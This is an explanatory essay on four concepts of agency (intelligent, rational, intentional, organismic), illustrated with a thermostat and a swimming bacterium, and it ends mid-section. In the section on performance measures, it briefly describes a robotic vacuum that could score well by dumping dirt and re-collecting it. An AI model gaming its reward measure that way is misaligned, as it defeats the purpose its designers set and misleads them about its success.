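# Four concepts of agency: intelligent, rational and intentional agents, and organisms as agents

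## What the four concepts say and where they come from

An agent, in the loosest sense, is something that acts. The word has different technical meanings in artificial intelligence, economics, the philosophy of action and theoretical biology, so an engineer may count a system as an agent when a philosopher would not. Disputes about whether bacteria, ant colonies or language models are agents therefore depend partly on facts about those systems and partly on what the speaker means by the word.

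A small bird is eating at a garden feeder when a hawk comes over the hedge, and the bird drops its seed and flies into a bush. A researcher in artificial intelligence could say that the bird sensed a change in its surroundings and responded to it. An economist could say that the bird chose to go hungry in safety rather than keep eating at some risk of death, and would ask whether a single ranking of options could account for this and the bird's other choices. A philosopher of action would ask whether the bird left because it believed a hawk was near and wanted to escape. A theoretical biologist might say that the bird has to keep rebuilding its body from what it eats, and that eating and fleeing are both ways of staying alive.

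All four descriptions could be true of the bird, but only some fit a plastic decoy that uses a light sensor and a motor to fold its wings whenever a shadow crosses it. The decoy senses and responds, but few people would say it has beliefs, and nothing it does keeps it in existence.

### Doing and happening

All four descriptions imply that the bird did something. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske uses a captive rat to distinguish doing something from being moved. The rat moves its paw to a lever to get food. On another occasion, a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it. The paw may travel the same path both times, but only the unaided movement is the rat's behaviour. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain that Dretske distinguishes the two by the location of the cause. A salient part of the cause is some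 event inside the rat when it presses the lever, whereas the salient causes are outside the rat when the scientist moves its paw.

Dretske concluded that a piece of behaviour is a process, not a bodily movement. The process is the causing of a movement M by an internal state C, and M is its visible product. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, traces the idea to a feature of ordinary speech. If a woman raises her arm, her arm rises, but it can also rise without her raising it. Explaining why her arm rises is therefore not enough to explain why she raises it.

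A minimal agent is anything that does something, in the sense that the immediate cause of its behaviour lies inside it. Cells divide, hearts beat and insect colonies swarm, so all of these are minimal agents, as are many machines. A species is not a minimal agent, because extinction happens to it when its last members die, even though "the species went extinct" has an active verb. A species also doesn't produce a daughter species. Instead, a lineage splits and its two branches diverge. Dretske offered the internal-cause condition as an account of behaviour, and his standard for agency was higher. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin takes Dretske's criteria to require that a system learn to produce its outputs selectively in response to inputs.

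The rat example makes the line between inside and outside look firmer than it is. If a light in the cage sets off the press, the chain of causes starts outside the rat, and the test then depends on which cause counts as "salient". Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, explains what philosophers mean by a passive movement with two examples that are hard to place on either side of the line: a hand that rises because of a magnetic pulse to the brain, and a kick from the knee reflex. Both movements run through the person's own nerves. The reflex kick probably passes Dretske's test, although most philosophers and physiologists would not call it an action.

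Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take this difficulty much further. They accept that a bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement and that a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not, but they argue that any such judgment depends on which variables an observer includes in the causal model. For some systems, they argue, an observer would find an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. This is a good reason to define a system's boundary before asking what the system does. It does little to weaken the original example, since any reasonable boundary around the rat excludes the scientist's hand.

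In the broadest sense of "agency" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* records, any two things in causal contact act on each other, so agency is nearly everywhere. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) requires only that a system store information and use it in later interactions, so two electrons count as an agent. Such wide uses lose the contrast between the rat and the scientist that makes the minimal concept useful.

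### The four concepts

In artificial intelligence, an intelligent agent is anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook presents the whole field as the study of such agents. Intelligence in this sense requires only flexible behaviour, so a plant that grows towards light qualifies.

Many intelligent agents are also goal-directed, meaning that they reach or maintain an end state by varying their means when conditions change. They need not represent the goal internally. Researchers who study animal learning use the term more strictly, for action that an animal guides by its knowledge of the outcome and the outcome's current value to it. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses it much more broadly, for the movement of a small thing within a larger field that directs it, as sunlight directs a sunflower. On that account, a rock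 falling in a well is minimally goal-directed, but it is not an agent because it lacks the internal hierarchical structure that agency requires.

In economics, by contrast, a rational agent is one whose choices are consistent enough for an observer to describe them as maximising a utility function. A utility function *u* assigns numbers to options so that the agent always chooses the available option with the highest number. Suppose a bird takes seed over suet and suet over crumbs. Then *u*(seed) > *u*(suet) > *u*(crumbs), so the bird must also take seed over crumbs. If it takes crumbs over seed, no assignment of numbers will work, because *u*(seed) would have to exceed itself. The bird's choices then violate a condition called transitivity. If an agent makes a definite choice between every pair of options in a finite list, transitivity is also sufficient for a utility function to exist,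 because the options can be ranked and numbered in order.

"It maximises utility" is an as-if description, which means that it fits the bird's behaviour without implying that the bird computes utility or has any mechanism that works that way. "Rational" here means consistent, not sensible. A bird that always preferred crumbs to seed could be consistent even if it slowly starved as a result.

The most demanding of the four concepts comes from the philosophy of action. An intentional agent is a being whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. "In the right way" excludes cases where a desire causes the desired movement only by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the outlook behind this concept to work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. Both treated intentional action as more basic than action in general and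 tied it closely to acting for a reason, though the causal requirement is Davidson's. Their model was the adult human being, and the philosopher Pacherie observes that anyone who starts from intentional agency finds it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds.

The remaining concept comes from theoretical biologists, who treat a living organism as an agent that acts to keep itself going. Their central term is autonomy, a system's capacity to produce and maintain itself and the conditions of its own existence. A bird, for example, turns seed into the muscle and feathers it uses to find more seed, whereas the decoy's owner bought its parts and decided what it was for. Wong reports that, on this view, an organism's goals are its own because they arise from what keeps it alive.

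Other authors use the same words differently. In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello proposes that among the ancestors of human beings, early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, early mammals were intentional agents and early apes were rational agents, and that in early humans agency became shared. Rational agency in his sense comes later than intentional agency, whereas in the economist's sense an insect with no beliefs might be rational. The biologists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use "minimal agency" for agency that requires a self-maintaining metabolism, so no present machine has it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list autonomy among the capacities of agents, by which they mean working more or less without outside control. A driverless taxi can have a good deal of this autonomy and still be unable to produce or repair itself.

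### Okasha's classification and the missing concept

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguished four concepts of agency in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) and returned to them in a 2023 article. He places them on a continuum, with the minimal concept at one end, the intentional concept at the other, and the intelligent and rational concepts in between. He tries to apply these concepts to organisms, and does not treat the organism as a concept of agency in its own right. He asks why anyone would want to call organisms agents, and which of the four concepts would serve that purpose.

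He finds two motives for describing organisms as agents. One is to say what distinguishes organisms from organs, tissues, species and ecosystems. This leads to the organisms-are-agents thesis, the claim that living organisms really have some or all of the attributes of agency. Some of its defenders also hope to correct a picture of evolution in which genes do everything and the organism merely carries them. The other motive is to explain organisms' evolved traits. Biologists who use the organism-as-agent heuristic treat an organism as if it were an agent for this purpose. For example, a biologist might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she "knows" it will not survive and does not "want" to waste milk on it. This is shorthand for why natural selection favoured the behaviour, and it can be a good explanation even if the rat knows no such thing.

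The thesis and the heuristic are logically independent. The thesis concerns what organisms do now, so it would hold for an organism assembled in a laboratory last week. The heuristic depends on evolutionary history, so it would not apply to that organism.

Okasha then applies his four concepts to the thesis that organisms are agents. The minimal concept is too weak, since so many things satisfy it. The intentional concept is too strong, since a bacterium swimming towards oxygen has no beliefs about where the oxygen is. The rational concept is irrelevant because defenders of the thesis are not mainly interested in choice. The intelligent concept comes closest, since virtually all organisms respond flexibly to their surroundings. But the single cells of a body and the vertebrate immune system do too, and the thesis was meant to distinguish the organism from its parts. Okasha suggests that all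 four concepts fall short because none of them captures autonomy.

That gap is the reason to give the organism its own concept, alongside the intelligent, rational and intentional agent, and to keep the minimal agent as the minimum for all four. This step is open to question, because some theorists of autonomy regard agency as only one component of autonomy. On their view, a system could do a great deal to maintain itself without yet acting.

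According to Okasha, which concept of agency the heuristic borrows depends on who is using it. Daniel Dennett's version, which rationalises behaviour as in the case of the rat and her pup, borrows the intentional concept. Alan Grafen's version, in which a well-adapted organism behaves as if it maximised a measure of fitness, borrows the rational one. Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, adds conditions on when such borrowing is legitimate. In a review of the book, Wilson singles out Okasha's warning against confusing the organism with natural selection itself. It is reasonable to treat a cactus as an agent whose spines serve its goal of survival, but it is often misleading to treat the evolutionary process as an agent that chooses spines.

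Okasha also requires "unity of purpose", meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes spread by making the plant male-sterile. Sterility benefits the genes but not the plant, so in this case the plant is not a unified agent. Wilson objects that such genetic conflicts are common enough for a strict reading of the condition to disqualify nearly every organism. On a relaxed reading, unity comes in degrees, and the condition no longer determines when a biologist should treat the gene rather than the plant as the agent.

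Gardner (2019), a working biologist, argues in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that Okasha spends too long on whether organisms resemble agents and too little on what biologists do with the idea. Okasha had said it is not generally useful in science to treat things as if they had attributes they lack. Gardner replies that scientists do this all the time in their models. Ecologists represent the size of a rabbit population with complex numbers, and physicists treat bodies as point masses. To ask what the best form of a trait would be, a biologist must specify an agent and a goal, because "best" means best for achieving that goal. The answer is a prediction that biologists can test without assuming that real traits are optimal.

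This is a persuasive defence of the heuristic, but it does not support the thesis, since a fiction can yield excellent predictions. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether the agency that biologists ascribe to plants and bacteria is real or only a useful fiction.

### Behaviour or internal structure

Wong separates two problems that philosophers usually treat as one. The problem of action is to tell which parts of a system's behaviour are exercises of its agency, and the problem of agenthood is to tell whether the system is an agent at all. Philosophers have concentrated on action because they began with healthy adult humans, whose agenthood nobody doubted. With an infant, a bacterium or a computer program, we first have to establish whether it is an agent.

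Wong finds two approaches to agency. The architectural approach, like a physiologist's, is to examine how clear cases of agents work inside and look for the same organisation elsewhere. This approach includes otherwise rival theories because each makes agency depend on some internal organisation, whether a faculty of reason, central control over peripheral parts, or the self-producing structure of a living thing. The behavioural approach is more like that of a field biologist who can only watch and interact with an unknown species.

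Dennett's intentional stance is the leading behavioural proposal. An observer who takes this stance ascribes beliefs and desires to a system and predicts that it will do what it rationally should, given those beliefs and desires. For example, someone who sees a mouse run from a cat can suppose that the mouse perceives the cat and fears it, and can predict its next move without knowing anything about its brain. Dennett holds that if such ascriptions pick out patterns in the mouse's behaviour that a purely physical description would miss, nothing more is required for the mouse to be an intentional system.

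Architectural theories tend to exclude possible agents that are built differently from familiar ones, a fault Wong calls chauvinism. Behavioural theories ascribe agency too readily. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that people see agency even in moving geometric figures. Wong adds that even if a system behaved convincingly, investigators would stop calling it an agent if they looked inside and found nothing that could plausibly support agency. He concludes that both architectural and behavioural evidence are necessary.

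That conclusion suits some of the concepts better than others. The evidence for a rational agent is purely behavioural. A record of choices is enough to identify one, and nothing found inside it could overturn the description, which is only as-if. The concept of an intelligent agent is nearly as behavioural. Applying it requires identifying what the system senses and does, but the system can be made of neurons, circuits or software. The minimal concept requires one fact about the interior, that the cause of the behaviour lies there. The organism concept is entirely architectural. A robot bird could match a living one movement for movement and still not qualify, because it does not make itself.

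Philosophers disagree about what makes something an intentional agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the causal theory are realists, who hold that ascribing a belief to a system is correct only if the system has an internal state with the right content. Dennett holds that it is enough for the ascription to predict the system's behavior successfully. Two people can therefore agree on every observation of a dog or a machine and disagree about whether it acts on beliefs.

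### Four questions for any candidate

Chai and Railton decline to rank agents on a single scale. They propose seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, the forming of expectations, decision-making, planning, learning and independence from outside control. Every system then has a profile, a point in a space of seven dimensions, and clusters of points might correspond to different types of agent. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, has a low profile, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room. The scheme is good at showing how one agent exceeds another in some respects and not in others. But consistency of choice is not among the seven capacities, and neither is self-maintenance, so a profile could not show where an economist and a biologist part ways over the same animal. Four separate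 questions can, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

- Does it sense and respond? An investigator changes the surroundings and watches whether the behaviour changes with them.
- Are its choices consistent? Here the test is to offer options in different combinations and look for patterns, such as cycles, that no utility function could produce.
- Do beliefs and desires cause what it does? Behaviour should shift when the system learns something new about the consequences of an act, or when those consequences lose their value. A realist will also want to know which internal states are responsible.
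- Does it maintain itself? This requires tracing where its parts and energy come from, and whether its own activity keeps up the supply.

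## A thermostat: agency as sensing and responding

A thermostat is about the simplest thing that researchers in artificial intelligence call an agent. Suppose one controls the boiler in a house. It turns the heat on when the room falls below 19 degrees Celsius and off when the room rises above 21. Between those limits, it leaves the heat as it is, which keeps the boiler from constantly switching on and off.

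In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig count anything as an agent if an observer can view it as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The thermostat's sensor is a thermometer, and its actuator is the switch on the boiler. Russell, Norvig and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

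### The agent function and its one bit of memory

Russell and Norvig call the input from an agent's sensors at one moment a percept. The agent function *f* maps every possible history of percepts to an action. In symbols, *f*: *P*\* → *A*, where *P*\* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and *A* is the set of actions. For the thermostat, a percept is a temperature reading, and the two actions are to heat for the next minute or not to heat. Here is a small part of its function:

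| Readings so far | Action |
| --- | --- |
| 18 | heat |
| 18, 20 | heat |
| 22 | don't heat |
| 22, 20 | don't heat |
| 22, 20, 18, 20 | heat |

The histories "18, 20" and "22, 20" end in the same reading but lead to opposite actions, so no rule that uses only the current reading can reproduce this behaviour. The thermostat has to carry something over from the past, and one bit is enough. Call the bit *m*. A reading below 19 sets *m* to 1, a reading above 21 sets it to 0, and any other reading leaves it alone. The thermostat heats whenever *m* is 1. (It also needs a starting value, say 0, in case the first reading is 20.)

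Those few rules are an agent program, which runs inside the thermostat. The agent function describes the behaviour abstractly, from the outside, and many different programs can implement the same function. In principle a program could just store the function as a table, but the table soon becomes too large. If the thermometer reads in whole degrees from 10 to 30, a table of every possible history of ten readings would need 21^10, or about 17 trillion, entries. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for playing chess would need at least 10^150 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For them, the central challenge of artificial intelligence is to produce rational behaviour from a smallish program instead of a vast table.

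The boiler's switch can store the bit, so the thermostat doesn't have to. Suppose the thermostat's actions are "switch on", "switch off" and "do nothing", and the boiler stays on or off until the next command. The current reading alone then determines the action, and the house warms and cools exactly as before. So whether the thermostat has a memory depends on whether the switch counts as part of it.

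### From reflexes to learning

Russell and Norvig rank agent programs by sophistication. A simple reflex agent applies condition-action rules to the current percept and ignores earlier ones. A thermostat whose only memory is the state of the boiler is a simple reflex agent.

A model-based reflex agent keeps an internal state that reflects parts of the world it can't currently perceive. It updates that state using a model, which is knowledge of how the world changes on its own and how the agent's actions change it. The thermostat that stores one bit has an internal state but hardly a model. A properly model-based thermostat might store the fact that the house loses a degree an hour on a cold night and use it to estimate the temperature in a bedroom without a sensor.

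That thermostat would still follow fixed rules about when to heat. A goal-based agent also has a description of the situation it should bring about, and it searches for actions that lead to it. If the goal is 20 degrees by seven in the morning, the room is at 15 and the boiler adds two degrees an hour, the program can work out that it has to start at half past four. If the owner then insulates the loft, changing one number in the model corrects the starting time for every later morning, whereas a reflex thermostat would need new rules.

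Goals only sort outcomes into successes and failures, so they don't help when comfort conflicts with cost or when success is uncertain. A utility-based agent gives each outcome a score and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Suppose a warm house at lunchtime is worth 10 if someone comes home and nothing if nobody does, and heating it uses fuel worth 4. If the chance that someone comes is 0.3, heating has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1. Not heating scores 0, so the thermostat leaves the heat off. If the chance rises to 0.5, the expected utility of heating is 1, so the thermostat turns the heat on.

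Any of these designs can also learn. Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into a performance element, which chooses actions; a learning element, which modifies the performance element; a critic, which reports how well the agent is doing; and a problem generator, which suggests experiments. A learning thermostat might start the boiler late one morning to measure how fast the house warms. It might also treat each time somebody turns the dial by hand as negative feedback on its recent choices.

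Learning is central to what Russell and Norvig mean by autonomy. In their usage, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. They illustrate this with a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody removes the ball on the way, the beetle continues as if it still had it, and makes the movements of plugging the nest. The simple thermostat is just as rigid, since it will keep signalling for heat after somebody cuts the wire to the boiler. But despite its inflexible behaviour, a beetle maintains its own body, so it can be autonomous in the biologist's sense without being autonomous in Russell and Norvig's.

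### Rational by whose measure?

Nothing so far requires an agent to behave well. Russell and Norvig add that requirement in their separate definition of a rational agent. The definition uses a performance measure, which is a rule for scoring the sequence of states the environment passes through. For every possible percept sequence, a rational agent selects the action with the best expected score, given those percepts and whatever knowledge it started with.

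Whether a thermostat is rational depends on how its performance is measured. Suppose it earns a point for every minute that the room is between 18 and 22 degrees, and the house warms and cools slowly enough that the thermostat always keeps the room in that range. No other program could score higher, so the thermostat is rational. If the measure also deducts points for fuel, a program that kept the room just above 18 degrees would score higher, so the same thermostat would not be rational.

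The definition concerns expected results, not actual ones. In Russell and Norvig's example, a man acts rationally when he crosses an empty street to greet a friend, even though a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills him.

Economists define a rational agent differently from Russell and Norvig. An economist starts from the agent's choices and looks for a utility function that fits them, whereas Russell and Norvig start from a measure and assess how well the agent does by it. If an electrician wired the thermostat backwards, so that it heated when the room was hot and stopped when the room was cold, an economist could find its behaviour perfectly consistent and even describe it as preferring extreme temperatures. By the owner's measure, it would be about as irrational as a thermostat can be. The economist's definition still covers any agent that is rational in Russell and Norvig's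 sense, since they hold that such an agent must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Usually the designer chooses the measure, and it is easy to choose a bad one. If a robotic vacuum cleaner is scored by how much dirt it picks up, it can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. It is better to score how clean the floor is. Russell and Norvig also insist on scoring the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its performance, because otherwise the agent could succeed by deluding itself. If a thermostat's score depended only on its own thermometer, a candle under the sensor could give it a high score while the house stayed cold.

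So the thermostat succeeds or fails by the standards of the people in the house. Russell and Norvig suggest that pain and hunger are hard-wired performance standards in animals, but no engineer chose them.

### Does the definition exclude anything?

A pocket calculator counts as an agent if an agent is defined as a thing that perceives and acts, since it perceives "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying "4". Russell and Norvig raise this example themselves and reply that the notion of an agent is meant as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They add that treating a calculator as an agent doesn't help anyone understand it.

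That is a reasonable reply for a textbook, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether a particular program is an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, every program is an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in a survey also called *Intelligent Agents*, feared that "agent" would become a noise word. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) makes much the same complaint about current AI systems.

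Wooldridge and Jennings responded by separating a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion requires a computer system to work without direct intervention and have some control over its own actions and internal state. It must also respond promptly to changes, communicate with other agents and take the initiative in pursuing goals. The thermostat works unattended and responds to changes, but it fails even the weak notion because it never takes the initiative. It also communicates with another agent only if the boiler counts as one. The stronger notion adds that people conceive of the system, or build it, using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. This test depends partly on who is describing the system, so two people could disagree about whether a program is a strong agent because one finds it natural to talk about its beliefs and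 the other doesn't.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a test that would exclude ordinary programs without requiring an agent to have a mind. After reviewing about ten existing definitions, they proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because the payslips it prints don't normally affect its next input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone runs it again. A spelling checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the writer types might pass.

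The thermostat passes the test because the heat it turns on raises its later readings. Franklin and Graesser readily accept this as one of the oddities that occur at the extremes of a definition. The test identifies a real feature, a loop from action back to sensing, but that feature is common, and even the float valve in a toilet cistern has it. The phrase "its own agenda" excludes neither device, because Franklin and Graesser allow an agenda to consist of goals that a designer put there.

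### Agents and devices

A later group of researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, replaced such checklists with calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the idea that anyone can describe a system in two ways. A device description gives outputs directly as a function of inputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses good actions for reaching it. An observer who starts with even odds can then apply Bayes' rule:

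P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d)

Here *M*g is the average probability of the observed outputs across all the agent descriptions considered, and *M*d is the same average across the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chose its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Described as an agent, it headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured the agent description by more than 900 to one. The agent description was still favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to make a journey that needed only 36. For random movement, the calculation gave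 the device description a probability of 0.92, though neither description fitted well.

In another run, the triangle moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal classified it as an agent, but the device description fitted better if the observer did not allow for them. The classification therefore depends on the observer's hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

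They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They contrast it with one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. That network only reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. On this approach, a pure reflex system can be a clearer case of an agent than a thermostat with a memory.

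### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

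Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, these chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left.

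To make this a general test, Kenton and colleagues distinguish the events in a single trial (the mouse's choice, its position, the reward) from the mechanisms that govern how each event depends on the others. The mouse's decision rule is one mechanism, and the slipperiness of the ice is another. The experimenter alters one mechanism and checks whether this changes the decision rule. Moving the cheese once isn't enough, because the mouse has no chance to adapt.

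The thermostat fails the test. Suppose an engineer replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room. At 18 degrees the thermostat turns the unit on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the unit on. But if the designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does pass. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen program it produces.

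They take from this the insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. That fits the thermostat well, since its standard of success came from outside it. But this is a slightly odd way to count the thermostat as an agent, because the larger system includes human designers, who would pass the test by themselves. A thermostat that kept relearning how its switch affects the room could pass without them. The causal test therefore divides Russell and Norvig's series of designs into systems that can revise their behaviour when their actions stop working and systems that can't.

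Abel and colleagues think that none of these tests can determine whether a system is an agent until we choose a reference frame. One part of the frame is a boundary around the system, and the thermostat's bit of memory has already shown how much can depend on that. Another is a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, because we can never determine a system's goal from its behaviour alone. A broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour.

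A frame must also specify what counts as adapting. A working thermostat adapts if it is enough for its output to change with the temperature, but not if its rule for turning readings into actions must change, because that rule stays the same. This explains why two tests of agency disagree about the thermostat. It passes Franklin and Graesser's test because its output responds to the room and affects it in turn, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which requires the rule itself to change.

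Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. They argue for this philosophically rather than proving it formally, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Their examples show that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the frame, but not that all frames are equally good. Attributing a goal to a working thermostat lets us predict what it will do on a cold night nobody has yet observed, while attributing one to a broken thermostat lets us predict only that its output will never change.

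### Does the thermostat believe that the room is cold?

If ascribing a goal to the thermostat helps to predict it, ascribing beliefs might too. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that this is legitimate. He considers a thermostat with the same two-degree band and ascribes to it exactly three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He also ascribes to it one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo or its own beliefs.

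McCarthy admitted that he meant this partly as a provocation, and that nobody needs beliefs to understand one thermostat. But he did set conditions for ascribing beliefs to machines. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, arise from observation and explain the machine's behaviour as a way of achieving its goals. An observer should also ascribe as few beliefs as possible, which means none to a stone. McCarthy saw some benefit in ascribing beliefs even to thermostats, because different models measure temperature in different ways and the three beliefs describe what the models have in common.

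Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can also help someone find a fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve. For similar reasons, he wanted to say that a thermostat still knows the room is too cold after somebody cuts its wires to the furnace. That thermostat is no longer an agent by Franklin and Graesser's test, because nothing it does affects what it senses.

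Daniel Dennett turned this kind of practical advantage into a theory of what belief is. *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, the observer ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and predicts its behaviour from them, as with the mouse that runs from the cat. Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if observers can reliably predict a large amount of its behaviour from the intentional stance.

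The strategy works on everything, even a lectern, which stays where it is just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett responds to this worry by pointing out that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictions we didn't already have. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham making the same point about a light switch. We can coherently treat the switch as a helpful agent that supplies current whenever it believes someone wants it, but "it does not buy us anything", because the mechanical account is simpler.

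This reply invites another objection, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians with perfect physics wouldn't need the intentional stance for human beings, just as engineers don't need it for thermostats, so perhaps people are believers only to observers with limited knowledge. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have placed the same order and so had the same effect on the market.

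Dennett concedes that his thermostat's beliefs are very thin. The same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat or rooms. He imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another job the box could do without changing its internal organisation. Eventually, he thinks, it is right to say that the device has beliefs about the room it heats, though he identifies no single step at which belief begins.

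Many philosophers reply that a system may lack beliefs and desires even if attributing them to it predicts its behavior. Dennett himself reports that an electrician once protected a pump from lightning by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to ground but is sometimes tricked into taking a worse one. The reasoning worked, but hardly anyone would conclude that lightning wants anything. Realists hold that good predictions are at most evidence of an inner state with the right content.

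Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher more sympathetic to Dennett, proposed a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. We can explain them together by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. The thermostat does not meet this condition, because one mechanism closes its switch every time and a mechanical explanation therefore already covers all the cases. This is a better reason for not attributing beliefs to the thermostat than its simplicity, because it also indicates what a more complicated machine would have to do for us to attribute beliefs to it.

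### The thermostat as a rational agent, an intentional agent and an organism

An economist can call the thermostat a rational agent, but that description rules out almost nothing the thermostat could do. It has only two options, to heat or not to heat, so its choices can never form a cycle. It sometimes heats at 20 degrees and sometimes doesn't, but the economist can treat it as indifferent at that temperature, or let its utility depend on which limit the room last crossed.

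On a realist view, the thermostat is not an intentional agent, because its inner states could just as well be about a water tank as about a room. Dennett would count it as one, but only in the most degenerate sense.

A thermostat is not an agent in the sense that applies to organisms. A factory made it, the power supply keeps it running, and it does nothing to repair itself. The temperature it maintains matters to the people in the house but doesn't affect whether the thermostat continues to exist. Franklin and Graesser note that a bacterium satisfies their definition just as the thermostat does. However, a bacterium will eventually starve if it never responds successfully to its surroundings.

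## A swimming bacterium: organisms as agents

*Escherichia coli*, a rod-shaped gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims to find food but cannot steer. Several long spiral filaments called flagella trail from its surface, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments wrap into a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. Biologists call this a run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot. The motors then turn anticlockwise again, and the cell sets off in a new, largely random direction.

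In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown used a microscope that automatically followed a single swimming cell. In uniform fluid, the average run lasted 0.86 seconds and the average tumble 0.14 seconds, and the cells swam at about 14 micrometres a second. When the concentration of an attractive chemical increased in one direction, runs in that direction lasted longer, while runs in the opposite direction lasted about as long as before.

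This small bias is enough to carry the cell uphill. Suppose a cell can only move up or down a line, and its runs last 1.2 seconds going up and 0.9 seconds going down. In one run each way, it gains 16.8 micrometres and loses 12.6, for a net gain of 4.2. The two runs and two tumbles take about 2.4 seconds, so the cell climbs a millimetre in nine to ten minutes.

### Comparing now with a few seconds ago

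To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect that conditions are improving. Comparing the concentrations at its two ends would be unreliable, because random variation in how many molecules arrive would easily hide the difference. If the concentration doubles every millimetre, that difference is only 0.14 per cent, whereas the concentration around the cell changes by about 1 per cent over a one-second run.

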